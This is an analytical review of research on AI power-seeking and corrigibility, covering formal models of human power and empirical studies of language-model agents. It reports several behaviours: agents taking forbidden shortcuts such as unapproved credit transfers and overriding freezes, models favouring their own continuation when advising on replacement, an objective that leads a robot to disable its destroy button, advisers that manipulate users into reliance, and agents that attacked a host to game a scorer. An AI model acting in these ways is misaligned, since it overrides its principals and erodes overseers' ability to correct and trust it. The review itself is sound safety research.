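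The same reasoning can lead a neutral agent to build a helper that keeps running after the agent is shut down, as long as the helper's coins count towards the agent's goal. Overseers might notice such a project, since the agent would have to train the helper or otherwise get it to do the right job. Defenders of POST add that a neutral agent won't spend resources on hiding the project merely to delay its own shutdown. But it would do so if discovery meant losing the helper's coins at every trajectory length. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to extend to any new agents a system creates, which neutrality about one's own shutdown doesn't ensure. The construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* also needs an extension to cover new agents.

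More agents also mean more decisions for people to check, and even a perfectly neutral agent is safe only if somebody notices that it needs shutting down. *The Oversight Game* studies when to use human oversight if people can check only some of an agent's decisions.

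## Power between agents and objectives that protect human power

An off switch protects people only while they can reach it and are willing to use it. Most of the designs so far limit what an agent can do but don't measure what people can do. When two agents share a world, each one's actions can increase or reduce what the other can achieve.

A measure of power between two agents has to specify whether one agent adapts to what the other does. Suppose a person stands at the hub of the map and an AI system locks the way to C. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the person notices the lock and changes plans, their POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3, because they now choose the better of two end states instead of the best of three. A person who sticks to their old plan will still head for C whenever it has the largest reward. If they earn nothing while stuck at the door, their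 POWER falls to 1/2.

### POWER on a shared grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, define POWER for a simulated human and a simulated AI on the same grid. They later released their code as POWERplay. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Let the human learn the best policy for its rewards while the AI moves at random.
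3. Freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn its own best policy against it.
4. Repeat for many pairs of reward functions, and average what each agent earns from each starting position.

For the human, the result is

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(s \mid \pi_H, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\big],$$

where $V_H$ is what the human earns when it follows its frozen policy $\pi_H$ and the AI follows $\pi_A$. The AI's POWER has the same form. The order of learning represents an AI that learns so fast that people seem to stand still. It also avoids a technical problem, since two agents that adapt to each other can have several Nash equilibria, each with different values. But this human behaves like the person who keeps walking to the locked door, so the results describe an extreme case.

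Harris and Suo vary how similar the two agents' goals are. For a goal correlation of 0.2, for example, they give the agents identical reward functions 20% of the time and unrelated ones otherwise. They then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions. If it is negative, positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

In a 3 by 3 grid, the human's POWER and the AI's POWER had a correlation of 1 when their goals were identical. In that case, the human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI used the better position on the human's behalf. When their goals were unrelated, the POWER correlation was about −0.5. It reached zero at a goal correlation of about 0.2, although that threshold depends on how the researchers mixed the goals.

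They then used a 31-cell maze and kept the goals unrelated. The agents could pass through each other in one version and could not occupy the same cell in the other.

| Planning horizon | POWER correlation, agents can overlap | POWER correlation, agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options when they stood side by side, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was low there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

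Harris and Suo call the negative correlations "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In the versions where agents can overlap, however, the correlations arise because they attach each reward to a joint position of both agents, so the human's reward depends on the AI's position as well as its own. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other without blocking it, and the POWER correlation would be exactly zero. The corridor is better evidence of conflict because the AI physically limits what the human can do. Even so, trapping the human is probably valuable to the AI partly because its rewards depend on where the human is.

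### An adviser whose influence grows

An AI system can also reduce someone's power without blocking anything. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages. At each step, the person does what the message recommends with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows their own plan. Reliance on the adviser changes according to

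$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how much the latest message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. Oberman's example is someone who asks for driving directions, finds them reliable and stops checking. A year later they can't find the route alone.

Oberman measures the person's power by the most value they can guarantee with their own plan, whatever the adviser recommends. Two results follow if the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. More reliance never increases the guarantee, whatever the person values. And if each step is worth between 0 and 1, the loss compared with having no adviser is at most

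$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, anyone can earn at most 10 in total. At 5% reliance, the person can lose at most 5. At 10%, the bound reaches 10, so it no longer rules out any loss. Loss of control therefore requires some influence, but a small amount may be enough over a long relationship.

The adviser in this model earns approval, and people who already rely on it approve of its answers more. It can give the most helpful answer, or give up a little approval now to build reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers immediate approval by 0.1. The first such message adds 0.01 to reliance, which raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. If reliance never fades and the relationship has no end, the discounted total of these later gains is 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.19 at $\gamma = 0.95$, so only the more patient adviser gains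 more than the 0.1 it gives up.

That adviser sends 64 such messages in a row and stops when reliance reaches about 47%. The person in the example would do a valuable task every time if left alone. The messages steer them to an easy alternative, so they can now guarantee only 53% of the original value.

Wiping the adviser's influence after each session can remove its incentive to build reliance. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first message that builds reliance returns 0.097 in a 15-round session, too little to make sending it worthwhile, and 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is just enough. The optimal adviser in a 16-round session sends only one such message and reaches 1% reliance, so this is a threshold for the incentive, not for serious harm.

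Checking at deployment that influence is low gives no lasting protection, because the conversation then changes that influence. A permanent cap on $\varepsilon$ limits how much of the guarantee the person loses. Neither a cap nor a reset undoes what the person has already done on the adviser's recommendation, such as selling a house.

Oberman's results are theorems, not measurements of real users. The model leaves out skills that fade with disuse, changes in what people want, and people who learn from advice and make a better plan of their own. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) addresses the loss of collective control. It models decisions in terms of coalitions and proposes metrics for finding the point where a shift in decision-making power could become irreversible.

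### Helping one person at another's expense

One response is to make human power the agent's goal. But an agent that maximises a single user's empowerment has no reason to protect anyone else. Oberman cites Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* as finding that such an assistant can disempower bystanders.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds for measuring this harm. Each world includes a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. The researchers estimate everyone's empowerment by simulating many possible futures, and compare it with their empowerment when the assistant moves at random. They vary the assistant's abilities and its objective, which is either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. A randomly moving assistant can also get in people's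 way, so a bystander could do better than under this baseline and still be worse off than with no assistant.

Suppose a user can reach five rooms and a bystander can reach four. An assistant can rearrange the building so that the user can reach eight and the bystander two.

| Way of judging | 5 and 4 rooms | 8 and 2 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| User's empowerment, in bits | 2.32 | 3 |
| Total rooms | 9 | 10 |
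| Sum of base-2 logarithms | 4.32 | 4 |

An assistant whose objective counts only the user makes the change, and so does one that maximises the total number of rooms. An assistant that maximises the sum of logarithms leaves the building alone, because halving the bystander's options lowers the sum by more than the user's gain raises it. But if the change gave the user 16 rooms, the sum would rise to 5, and this assistant would make the change.

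### Computing one person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that gives stronger protection to people with fewer options. Their agent, which they call a robot, starts with a wide range of goals a person might have, each defined as a set of states to reach. It never tries to learn what anyone actually wants.

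For each goal, the robot predicts what the person would do. The model assumes that they act partly from habit and otherwise tend to choose actions that seem likely to work, with some mistakes. It also assumes that they expect the worst from the robot among the actions it hasn't ruled out. The robot then estimates the probability $v_g$ that the person would reach goal $g$, given what the robot actually plans to do. The person's power in bits is

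$$W = \log_2 X, \qquad X = \sum_g v_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta$ to 2, which gives more weight to reliable control. A person who can reach either of two goals for certain has $X = 2$ and one bit of power. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, they can reach each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so $X = 4 \times 1/4 = 1$ and their power is zero. Empowerment is one bit in both cases.

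Under the cautious model of the person, the robot has a reason to make its behaviour predictable. Suppose the robot offers two buttons for two services. Without labels the person has to guess, so each goal succeeds half the time, $X$ is 1/2 and power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to honouring the labels, power rises to 1 bit.

Human error also limits how many options the robot offers. The best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the right option. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot would offer 19 options, giving 2.40 bits of power. If 100 options were available, a robot that maximised empowerment would offer them all, giving only 1.51 bits because the person would pick the right one just 17% of the time.

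### Adding up people and time

The robot's reward at each moment combines everyone's power:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

Here $X_h$ is the value of $X$ for person $h$. With $\xi = 1$, each person contributes a penalty of one divided by their $X$, so the people with the fewest options matter most. In the building example, the penalties add up to $1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45$ before the change and $1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625$ after it, so the robot leaves the building alone. It would do so no matter how many rooms the user gained, because the bystander's penalty of $1/2$ alone is larger than the original total of 0.45.

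The exponent $\eta$ is slightly above 1 to discourage large swings in power over time. Suppose the penalties in two successive periods could be 0.75 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.5. Without the exponent, the total penalty is 1.5 either way. With $\eta = 1.1$, it is 1.457 for the steady plan and 1.467 for the uneven one. The robot's long-term objective adds up these rewards, discounting later ones.

In their only experiment, Heitzig and Potham put one robot and one human in a small grid world. A locked door separated the human from a green square that the human wanted to reach. The robot didn't know this goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore lead a robot to help a human whose goal it doesn't know. The experiment had only one human and no conflict of interest, so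 it couldn't test how the robot treats a bystander or whether it would keep power for itself.

### Why the robot doesn't fully maximise

The robot chooses better actions more often but not always. If $Q(a)$ is the long-term value of action $a$, which is always negative here, then

$$\Pr(a) \propto (-Q(a))^{-\beta_r}.$$

In the experiment, $\beta_r$ rose to 5. At that value, a robot choosing between two actions worth −1 and −2 would pick the better one 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham want some randomness so that the robot can improve its model of the world. They also expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice those aspects for a tiny gain in it.

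This protection is weaker than it looks because it depends on how many actions the robot has. With one action worth −1 and 100 worth −2, the robot would choose the best action only 24% of the time. Unlike a quantiliser, this rule doesn't draw from a trusted set of plans, so a large number of bad actions can together be more likely to be chosen than a good one.

### Deriving the formula from requirements

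In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) start with the properties a measure of power should have and prove which formulas satisfy them. The table lists some of these properties.

| Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Moving capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises a person's power | Reliable control counts for more, so $\zeta > 1$ |
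| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which situation gives more power | Each probability enters as a power, $v^{\zeta}$ |
| Power over two unrelated situations adds up | The total enters through a logarithm |
| Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | A person's weight shrinks to zero as their power grows |
| Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement | The group measure is averse to inequality |

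With a few further requirements, the group's power at one moment has to be

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}.$$

For any given $\xi$, this ranks situations at a single moment in the same order as the 2025 formula. The requirements permit several rules for how a person's chance of reaching a goal declines with delay, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest. The designer still has to set the parameters. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves testing to a companion paper.

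One theorem shows how much the choice of $\xi$ matters. Taking away a person's last choice between two options means reducing them from one bit to zero. If $k$ other people have one bit each, no gain to them can make up for this loss as long as

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

With $\xi = 1$, the value used in 2025, this protects a person against gains to one other person, but not to several. Suppose three people have two options each, so the total penalty is 1.5. If the robot leaves the first person with a single option and gives the other two people eight each, the penalty falls to $1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25$, and the robot would count the change as an improvement.

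The 2025 paper lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the agent's likely behaviours, but this can be true of humans' total power while an individual loses their last choice. To keep gains to 8.1 billion others from outweighing that one person's loss, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. The agent's objective would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

Clark thought a welfare goal might give too little protection to the few people who can override the agent. Because this objective gives powerful people low weight, it gives those overseers even less weight than a welfare goal would if they have many options. With $\xi = 1$, cutting an overseer's power from 10 bits to 5 lowers the objective by 0.030, and raising someone else's from 1 bit to 1.1 increases it by 0.033, so the two changes together raise the objective. The calculation leaves out what everyone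 might lose once the overseer can no longer correct the agent, so an agent with a good model of the world might still refuse the trade. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's power to affect one another's power.

### Confirmation, pausing and destruction

The objective gives the robot some reasons to accept human control. The robot will sometimes ask for confirmation, because an order may be a mistake. In one of the 2026 examples, a person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and discounts each step by 0.99. Their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once and 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation would lower the chance to 0.958, because of the delay and the extra opportunities for error.

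Heitzig and Potham also analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use either button too often or believes they depend heavily on its help. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently remove that help.

Suppose a person has 3 bits of power with the robot's help and 1 bit without it, and a working destroy button adds 1 bit until someone presses it. With $\xi$ and $\eta$ both equal to 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the robot should leave the button working only if it expects the chance of a press at each step to be less than about 0.17%. People could then rely on the button mainly when the robot expected them not to use it. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would be especially likely to disable the button, and people might need the button in that case.

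### Whether the agent would gather power for itself

The objective counts only human power, so the robot's own power has no value in itself. The robot could still acquire a lot of power to help people. Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect its own existence, and they acknowledge that it might end up with more power than the people it serves. Their example is a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. In 2026, they added that it is debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem if human power grows along with the robot's.

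Whether an objective protects human power depends on what counts as human power. Heitzig and Potham estimate what people can achieve given what the robot actually plans to do. By this measure, people would have a lot of power even if a robot controlled every factory, as long as it reliably produced whatever they asked for. Oberman measures what a person can guarantee whatever the adviser does. By this measure, the same people would have very little power, since the robot could stop producing at any time. Heitzig and Potham's measure is reasonable if the robot's objective and its model of the world are correct and will stay that way. Oberman's is better suited to a safety assessment, which has to allow for errors in both.

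Heitzig and Potham mention a change that would bring their measure closer to Oberman's. The robot would plan as if it had a small probability of turning into an agent that acts at random or even tries to minimise human power. They suggest this to reduce people's dependence on the robot, but it could also discourage the robot from accumulating power.

Suppose the robot can take over a resource and use it to give a person 4 bits of power, but the person would have none if the robot turned hostile. If the robot leaves the resource alone, the person has 3 bits either way. With $\xi$ and $\eta$ equal to 1, the penalty is 1/16 if the robot takes the resource and stays helpful, 1 if it takes the resource and turns hostile, and 1/8 if it leaves the resource alone. The robot should take over the resource if it assumes less than about a 6.7% chance of turning hostile, and leave it alone if it assumes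 more. The designer would have to fix that probability in advance, because a robot confident in its own good intentions would estimate it as close to zero.

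## Tests for power-seeking in language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far are equations or small programs, so their designers know what the agents value. Nobody can look up a language model's goals in the same way. Researchers can observe what the model writes and what it does on a computer, but the same act can have very different causes.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave AI agents the job of keeping a team's cloud services running when the team was 500 credits short. Company policy required finance to approve any transfer from another team, but the agents had a tool that could make the transfer without approval. Some of them used it. There are at least four possible explanations:

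- The agent has a power motive, so controlling more credits is rewarding in itself.
- The agent treats power as a means. It collects credits because a larger stock would help with whatever it has to do next.
- The agent is removing an obstacle. The shortfall stands between it and a finished task, and the transfer gets it past.
- The agent is imitating text. Models learn from vast amounts of writing in which employees bend budget rules under pressure and fictional computers fight to stay on.

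Which explanation is right affects how we should expect the agent to behave in other situations. An agent that only removes obstacles would ignore most opportunities for power, but it could do serious harm if the obstacle were a safety rule or a person. An imitator's behaviour would depend on what kind of story the situation resembled.

### Shortcuts in office tasks

The results of earlier tests were open to doubt. A model that seeks power in the text adventures of the 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark may only be playing a part. In 2025, researchers reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown while solving maths problems, but a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller's team therefore built seven realistic office tasks with written policies, working tools and an official way to finish.

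Each task also offered a shortcut. Depending on the task, an agent could transfer credits, draw on a restricted reserve, submit a job under the wrong account, override a maintenance freeze, disable the controls that would end a training run, stop the decommissioning of a virtual machine, or leave hidden notes for future sessions. A program checked the resulting files and services for signs of the shortcut, so the score didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions.

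Each of ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, producing 1,680 samples. The program flagged 84 samples, and the researchers added two after reading the transcripts, for a rate of 5.1%. The table breaks this down by version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the differences they publish.

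| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a forbidden shortcut and a working official route | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes with existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 | 0.5% |
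| Shortcut forbidden and official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate combines different cases. In 18 of the 86 positive samples, the policy permitted the shortcut. When the policy clearly forbade it and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 samples, or 2%. Blocking the official route raised the rate to about nine times the baseline.

Models differed just as much. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases, so the 5.1% average does not describe any one model or task. It also does not cover the newest models, since the researchers checked the transcripts with later ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

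That check found a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it wrote something linking the shortcut to its task. When the official route was blocked in the credit task, GLM-5.1 transferred the 500 credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the accounts later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

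A follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that many of these violations are easy to prevent. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts and a blocked official route, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking policy, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and letting the agent finish by reporting that it was stuck. With the last change, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report.

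The study has some weaknesses. Three AI models did most of the transcript classification, and nobody has validated their classifications against human judgement. Two of the 37 positives with a blocked route appear to be scoring errors, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to tamper with anything in them. The tasks are also short and have no real users or lasting consequences. Only 11 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without saying so.

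### Advice about one's own replacement

A model's advice could also reveal a bias toward its own survival. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should replace the old one with the new one. The model played the old system in one version of the prompt and the new system in the other. Both versions used the same scores, and the new system was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

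In one scenario, the new system scored almost 5 points higher on average than the old one. When the model gpt-oss-20b played the old system, it advised the company to keep that system, citing its integration with safety and audit systems that were not in the prompt. It recommended the upgrade when it played the new system.

The "self-preservation rate" is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, and switching to the new one when it plays the new one. A model that gives the same advice in both roles scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores 25%. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%.

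The table shows the full set of outcomes for four models. The last two columns separate bias from noise, because a model that answered at random would fill them equally. (The figures for Claude and Grok differ slightly from their headline rates.)

| Model | Keeps the old system in both roles | Upgrades in both roles | Favours its own role both times | Favours the other role both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
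| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

Claude's low score doesn't mean it judged consistently. It recommended against its own role in almost a quarter of scenarios. In a separate test with real benchmark results, it accepted replacement by nearly every challenger, including some that scored lower than it did.

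Role-playing is a simpler explanation for the high rates than self-preservation, which is how Migliarini and colleagues interpret them. Some of the prompts tell the model "You must speak as the system described", and one asks whether the company should "fight to retain" it. A model told to speak as a printer might argue just as strongly for keeping the printer.

The study included a neutral role, in which the model compared the two systems as an outsider. Its advice as the new system mostly matched this neutral advice, while its advice as the old system often did not. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from resistance to replacement. However, the new system always had the better average score, so loyalty to it would usually lead to the right advice. A model that was equally loyal in both roles could therefore produce the same pattern. A better control would be to have the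 model speak for a product that is not an AI system.

Instructions and reasoning also changed the results greatly. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct that it should accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. More reasoning before answering lowered gpt-oss-20b's rate from 69.8% to 37.9%. Reasoning may help a model compare the scores instead of playing its role, or it may help the model recognise the test. Suppressing the internal signal of test awareness in two models did not make either more biased, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

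The models only gave advice and had no means of preventing their replacement. A model that writes "keep me" may not resist replacement when it has the chance, and a model that gives modest advice may still tamper with a control that gets in its way.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

If optimising for rewards teaches models to seek power, the tendency should grow during reinforcement learning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tests this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

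The model first learned to copy example responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then learned from pairs of better and worse responses through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers, for example in mathematics or coding, and rewards correct ones.

At 16 points in this process, the researchers gave the model the same 76 prompts about situations such as an impending shutdown or a chance to deceive. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental goals, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored them as a check.

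| Stage | Positive responses out of 76 | Rate | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| End of RLVR | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. It is doubtful that RLVR caused the rise, because most of it happened during DPO. The peak at step 200 is well above the values on either side, but the two judges also agreed least there, at 55.3%. That is close to chance, since two judges who each flagged half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

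The decline is better supported. Between SFT and the end of RLVR, 13 prompts stopped producing positive responses and only 3 started. A simple two-sided test on those 16 changes gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. The paper's own *p*-values differ between its abstract (0.015 and 0.03) and its main text (0.009 and 0.02), but all of them support a decline. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR.

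A limit of 1,024 tokens per response complicates this. If RLVR made the model's reasoning longer, the limit might have cut off responses before the model described its plan, which would lower the score without making the plan any safer. Some of the prompts also encourage the behaviour being tested. For example, one includes an instruction to add any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

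The results count against the idea that any reinforcement learning steadily increases talk of power-seeking. They are weaker evidence about training on long practical tasks. Money, influence and survival bring a model no extra reward when it solves a maths problem, but all three might help an agent that runs a business for a month. A quarter of the responses were already positive after SFT, before the model had received any rewards, and imitation of text could easily explain those.

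### Agents that exceeded their authority

Agents have also exceeded their authorised scope outside these experiments. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, which assesses the risks of AI agents, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.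 This account of their motives is provisional because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can tell the four explanations apart by changing the situation and comparing how the agent acts, but not from a single act. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the credit task.

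| Change to the task | Power motive | Power as a means | Obstacle removal | Imitation of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer no longer helps | Agent takes credits anyway | Takes them if later tasks might need them | Leaves them alone | Does what such characters usually do |
| Thousands of credits are available | Takes as many as it can | Takes extra if later tasks might need them | Takes 500 | Does what such characters usually do |
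| The other team asks for its credits back after the task | Resists | Resists if it expects to need them | Returns them | Does what such characters usually do |
| The same choice appears in unfamiliar wording | No change | No change | No change | Behaviour changes |

*Instrumental Choices* varied whether a permitted shortcut was useful. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 samples when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was useless. This is the best evidence here against a power motive, since an agent that valued control for its own sake would also have taken some of the useless shortcuts.

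Several details fit the explanation that the agents were removing obstacles to their tasks. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly that amount. In some runs, Gemini 3 Flash overrode a maintenance freeze, finished its deployment and then restored the freeze, which an agent trying to keep control would have no reason to do. During the Hugging Face attack, one of the coordinating agents seemed to lose interest after others found nothing there that would help with its task. METR notes that this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

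These tests are much worse at distinguishing removing obstacles from seeking power as a means to an end. Each office task ends when the agent finishes it, so spare credits would have no later use. Even an agent that fully understood the value of power would have little reason to gather more than it needed. Researchers could give agents a series of linked tasks, with resources that carry over, and see whether the agents start to stockpile them.

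Imitation is also hard to rule out. Dramatic language did not produce more shortcuts, as it should have if models were acting out stories about desperate machines. But with only three or four cases in each version, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Models might also be imitating ordinary employees, who tend to bend rules when the official process fails. To test for imitation, researchers would need to rewrite the same choice in several unfamiliar forms and compare the results.

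The models' training could also provide evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for such investigations, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If a model began bypassing controls only after training rewarded it for finishing tasks, imitation alone would be an unlikely cause.

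Evidence from real use broadly agrees with the office-task results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The rate of 5.1% in the office tasks is compatible with "routinely" because those tasks were easy. Agents completed 98.9% of them when the official route was open, so they rarely needed a shortcut.

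The absence of known attempts to gain long-term power is only moderately reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments hard to stop. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves and could have withdrawn without public notice, so the report is not a complete record of what their agents did.

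### Fitting a model of competing drives

None of the three studies fits a formal model of competing drives to a language model. The closest in form is Migliarini and colleagues' regression, which predicts a model's advice from its role and the difference in test scores. For gpt-oss-20b, changing the role changed the odds of recommending the upgrade by a factor of about 30, while one unit of the rescaled score difference changed them by a factor of about 1.8. The regression measures how strongly the role affects the answer, but it does not include rising and falling tendencies like those in Revelle's model. Each scenario is also a separate decision, so a drive could not depend on earlier ones.

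In the office tasks, agents usually tried the official route before taking the shortcut. An agent with no drives would do the same if it learned that the official route didn't work, though the pattern also looks a little like a tendency building up until it overcomes an inhibition.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling some agents at the start that the official route is blocked. An agent that only needs to know this should take the shortcut at once, or not at all. If a tendency has to build up, the agent should still take longer to act. To show that two drives compete, the researchers would also need to give the agent a second goal, such as helping a colleague, and vary how recently it had satisfied each goal. They could then fit one model in which past choices have a lasting effect and another in which they don't, and compare how well each predicts choices that were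 not used to fit it.
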